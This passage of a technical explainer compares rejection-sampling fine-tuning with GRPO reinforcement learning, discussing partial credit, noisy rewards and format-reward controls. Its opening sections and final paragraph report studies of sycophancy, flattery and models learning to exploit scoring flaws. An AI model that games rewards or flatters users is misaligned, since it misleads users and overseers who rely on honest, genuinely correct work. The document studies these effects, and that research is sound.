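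One of the methods works much like the noisy training of 2019. A model answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. On average, this lowered the rate at which models exploited the scoring by 48.5 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10 points. The models in the sycophancy tests were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training taught them to answer the altered prompts the same way. The method therefore helps only if the answers to clean prompts are good, as they mostly were in earlier work that used it successfully.

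Selection seems to matter for sycophancy in particular. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average when models trained on their most likely answer to each prompt, without any scoring. It rose by 4.2 points when they trained on the most confident of three answers, and by 7.8 points when they revised their own drafts first. Rejection sampling with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers misbehave more often. But scores and misbehaviour were mostly only weakly related in their measurements, so this mechanism can't explain most of the changes they saw.

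The danger may be smaller for models already trained to follow instructions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but stayed almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. More worrying for both kinds of model, the average compliance score on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The comparison is with the same models before that training, not with models fine-tuned on curated answers, so other kinds of fine-tuning might have the same effect.

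None of these methods used a rule-based checker like the one RFT uses. A checker with the right answer to the arithmetic problem would reject a response that confirmed the user's mistake, which would make that form of sycophancy rarer. It would not detect flattery in an otherwise correct answer. If flattering answers pass as often as plain ones, filtering leaves their share unchanged. But if 20% of a model's answers are flattering and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the others, flattering answers make up 27% of the kept samples, even though the checker does not reward flattery itself.

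## Comparisons with reinforcement learning on the same reward

RFT discards every answer that fails the checker. Reinforcement learning can use the same prompts and scores, but also trains on the failures by making them less likely. Comparing the two methods shows what RFT loses by discarding failed answers.

### How GRPO uses a group of scores

GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage. This is the distance between the answer's score $r_i$ and the group's average $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's scores:

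$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

The eight invoice samples have an average reward of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which gives:

| Samples | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Weight in RFT with a cut-off at zero |
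|---|---|---|---|
| 1 that cannot be parsed | −1 | −2.43 | 0 |
| 2 with two correct fields | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 3 with three correct fields | 0.25 | +0.35 | 1 |
| 2 with four correct fields | 0.5 | +0.90 | 1 |

GRPO pushes perfect records up more than twice as hard as records with one error, while RFT treats them alike.

If all eight samples have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when all the answers are perfect, when all fail, or when all eight records have the same wrong date. In the last case, RFT with a cut-off at zero would train on all eight and reinforce the mistake.

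Sagtani and Garg (2026) found in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* that such ties are common under partial credit. Their 3-billion-parameter model had to diagnose faults in failed training runs, and a program scored each part of its answer. After fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers, the model still made errors on 160 of the 200 harder test tasks. On 95 of those, its three sampled answers earned identical scores. Sixty steps of GRPO then added 0.22 points on the main types of task, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on a test set with altered wording and task variants. Sagtani and Garg suspect that the ties left GRPO with little to learn from, but they did not test this. Their fine-tuning data was correct by construction, so the study is not direct evidence about RFT.

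With pass/fail scores, the formula also gives more weight to rare successes. If a share $p$ of the group passes, each passing answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1.73 when two of eight pass and 0.38 when seven do. In large groups, the total upward push for a prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt that the model passes 90% of the time gets about 1.4 times the push of one that it passes 5% of the time, compared with 18 times under RFT without a cap.

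### A controlled comparison on one task

*Is it RL or Data?* compared RFT and GRPO on synthetic problems with a single whole number as the answer. Each problem starts with a range of integers, filters and transforms them in several steps, and asks for a result such as a count or a median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and there were three sets of training prompts:

- Easy: 100 problems that the model usually solved.
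- Mixed: 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, so that a GRPO group would probably contain both successes and failures.

RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and fine-tuned on the rest. GRPO trained for 300 steps, sampling eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. Each method thus sampled 19,200 answers on the easy and mixed sets, but RFT sampled only 14,016 on the curated set. RFT had the advantage of 27 trial runs for choosing its settings, while GRPO used one recipe taken largely from earlier work.

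The table shows accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token, except in the third column, where it samples answers at temperature 1.0. The RFT and GRPO rows are averages over three seeds, apart from the two control runs at the bottom.

| Training | Test problems | Test problems, sampled answers | Harder problems | Harder problems, answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
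| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 28.5% | 14.8% |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 28.8% | 15.0% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, format reward only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
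| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 22.0% | 7.5% |

On the test problems, GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 points with easy prompts, 9.2 with mixed ones and 10.9 with curated ones. Only the last comparison was part of the original plan. A single round of RFT barely changed the model's most likely answers.

Most of GRPO's gain with mixed prompts came from the hardest third of the test problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. The RFT models stayed between 23% and 30% on those problems. They had few hard examples to learn from, since hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 kept answers. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

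RFT scored 2.7 points lower with curated prompts than with mixed ones, contrary to the study's prediction that curation would close most of the gap between RFT and GRPO. The prediction was based on the fact that GRPO already ignores prompts whose answers all pass or all fail. The 2.7-point difference is too small to show that curation did harm, because running the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. GRPO gained nothing from curation either. When it trained on the mixed prompts, the share of prompts whose answers all received the same score grew from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so GRPO was already doing much of the selection itself.

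Repeating RFT for three rounds, with new samples from the latest model each time, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. Some of that gain may come from training on more samples for more steps. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, its comparisons within each group, its 300 refreshes of the samples or its higher learning rate. The study did not separate these effects.

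The harder problems, which had larger ranges and six to eight steps, are the closest test of the claim about robustness. Single-round RFT improved on the original model by 0.5 to 3.5 points, but changing the machine could shift these scores by up to 5 points. The results therefore do not clearly show that training on self-generated answers helped with harder problems.

GRPO's scores on the harder problems are difficult to interpret because its models wrote longer solutions and often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, and any answer cut off there counted as wrong. When the models answered again with twice the limit, GRPO with curated prompts led single-round RFT by 11.5 points instead of 3.0, although 11% to 31% of its answers were still too long. This check came after the main results, but it suggests that the original limit had reduced GRPO's measured advantage.

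### What a format reward achieves by itself

One control run rewarded any answer that finished within the limit and clearly stated a final result, even if the result was wrong. Sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, higher than any RFT model achieved. Accuracy on the most likely answers fell slightly, so the model had probably not become better at solving the problems. It had learned to finish its attempts, which raised the share of sampled answers with a clearly stated result from 77% to 99%.

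RFT had a similar but weaker effect, raising that share to between 82% and 85%. Its gain of 9 to 12 points in sampled accuracy could therefore come entirely from better formatting. Without this control, researchers who measured only sampled accuracy might have credited RFT with better reasoning.

The same problem affects tests of transfer. None of the models trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems in this study. Accuracy on them was 88.0% before training, 90.9% to 91.9% after single-round RFT, 92.7% to 93.3% after GRPO, and 93.2% after training with the format reward. An improvement on a different benchmark can look like generalisation when the model has mostly learned how to present an answer. Each control had only one run, so its exact scores are uncertain.

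### When the model keeps drawing new samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller gap between filtering and GRPO. They used a large pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and then trained on the correct ones. They call this RAFT, after the method of Dong and colleagues, and also tested an improved version, RAFT++, which adds clipping and adjusts for changes in the model since it wrote the samples. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was:

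| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its answers had quickly become less varied, which left fewer new solutions for the filter to select. Loosening the clipping limit preserved more variety and improved the later results. Training on failures may therefore help by keeping the model from settling on a few solutions too early.

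Training on failures can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tested a simpler form of reinforcement learning that gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, without subtracting a group average. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, this method makes all of them less likely without indicating what to write instead. Leaving out such prompts substantially improved training. GRPO does this automatically, because the answers all get the same score.

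Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is itself a form of filtered fine-tuning. With pass/fail rewards and the same advantage for every token in an answer, its objective splits into a term that raises the probability of right answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones. They built a version of fine-tuning with both terms and equal weights, and another that used only right answers, like RFT. All versions sampled from the current model. Their accuracies include two tests of transfer, in which models trained on GSM8K answered harder problems from MATH:

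| Test and model | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.7% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.0% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6% | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| MATH after GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 30.2% | 33.0% |
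| MATH after GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 48.6% | 49.4% | 34.0% |

Fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers mostly came close to GRPO, while using only right answers usually lowered scores by a few points, and in one case by 18. The transfer results are inconsistent. GRPO was the best method for the smaller Llama model, but it lowered the larger model's score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while both kinds of fine-tuning raised it. Leaving out the wrong answers did not improve transfer for either model.

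These results can fit with the larger gap in *Is it RL or Data?* if the most important factor is how often the model draws new samples. In that study's main RFT runs, the model sampled once and then trained for several passes on answers to at most 100 prompts. Such a dataset includes few answers to problems the original model found hard. With continual sampling, an improving model solves more of these problems and can learn from those solutions too. The partial recovery after three rounds also fits this explanation. But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and number of prompts, and none tested the full range of sampling frequencies.

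The choice of accuracy measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues reported sampled accuracy, and by that measure GRPO led RFT on the mixed counting problems by even more, almost 23 points. Developers usually run RFT for one round or a few, and for that use the larger gap is probably the better guide.

### Why reinforcement learning can tolerate wrong rewards

The belief that noise is harmless comes partly from experiments with false rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers received 1 and right ones 0. With the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak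 of 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed at 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise.

Lv and colleagues conclude that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. In support, they rewarded another model only for phrases such as "First, I need to", with no credit for correctness. It peaked at 70.2% before its solutions grew too long for the limit. However, the starting score of 5% suggests that the model often failed to present its answers properly, so much of the gain in every run may have come from formatting.

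There is also a simpler explanation for the tolerance, which doesn't require wrong answers to have any value. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that reversing every pass/fail reward in a GRPO group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-q)A_i + q(-A_i) = (1-2q)A_i$$

At 40% noise, the average push is a fifth of its normal size but still in the right direction. At 50%, it is zero. PPO has no group average, but the same arithmetic applies to its rewards. At 40% noise, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The factor $1-2q$ is a special case of the difference $t-f$, which Rad and colleagues found determines whether learning succeeds.

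Plesner and colleagues partly confirmed this tolerance in experiments that trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems. The model's average score late in training was within one point of the clean runs when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and two points lower than the clean runs at 30%. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, so larger losses are possible.

The pattern of the errors also mattered. Lv and colleagues' best score was 0.900 without noise. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for whole groups of answers and 0.864 when they reversed them for individual answers. GRPO's formula suggests why. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing all their rewards still leaves eight identical scores, so every advantage is zero. Reversing only one gives that right answer an advantage of −2.65. The researchers had assumed that errors in individual answers would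 have little effect on final performance.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* disputes the broader claim that reinforcement learning is robust to noise. It re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answer keys from earlier research and found that at least 16% were correct. With those removed, models trained on the wrong keys were 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than models trained on correct ones. Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, but even 10% lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Natural errors also lowered accuracy. On a set of database questions for which people had corrected 62% of the reference queries, models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one.

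According to *Checking the Checkers*, these findings are compatible because the errors differed in kind. Random reversals largely cancel out. The wrong answer keys came from a model's own mistakes, so they consistently rewarded errors that the model already tended to make. With the wrong keys, the model earned more than twice as much reward during training as it did with correct ones, and its solutions became shorter.

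Old benchmarks can exaggerate the tolerance further. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Llama models improved little or got worse. One proposed reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. It could reconstruct over half of them from their first 60%. On the newly generated counting problems in *Is it RL or Data?*, a random reward lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

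### Why this tolerance does not carry over to RFT

In reinforcement learning, later updates can cancel the effect of a false reward. For example, if wrong answers receive a reward 40% of the time, they receive less than right answers would the other 60% of the time. In RFT, a false reward puts a wrong answer into the training data, where the model may train on it several times. RFT discards failed samples, so they can't counteract the error.

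Suppose 40% of scores are reversed at random, so right answers pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%. If a model starts with 5% right answers on equally hard questions, the purity formula gives a kept set that is 93% wrong. A model that copied this set exactly would improve only to about 7% accuracy. Each further round with new random reversals would multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.5, so accuracy would take ten rounds to pass 72%. Reinforcement learning can reach that accuracy in one run because it draws new samples at every step.

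Even ten rounds would not be enough with an ordinary rule-based checker, because its systematic errors don't average out. In the closest parallel from reinforcement learning, training on answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy at every noise level.

False positives in fine-tuning data may also cause trouble when RFT serves as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study that fine-tuned six models on traces, 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the scoring. Two of the six began to use the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models learned the exploit without the fine-tuning, but their performance only levelled off.
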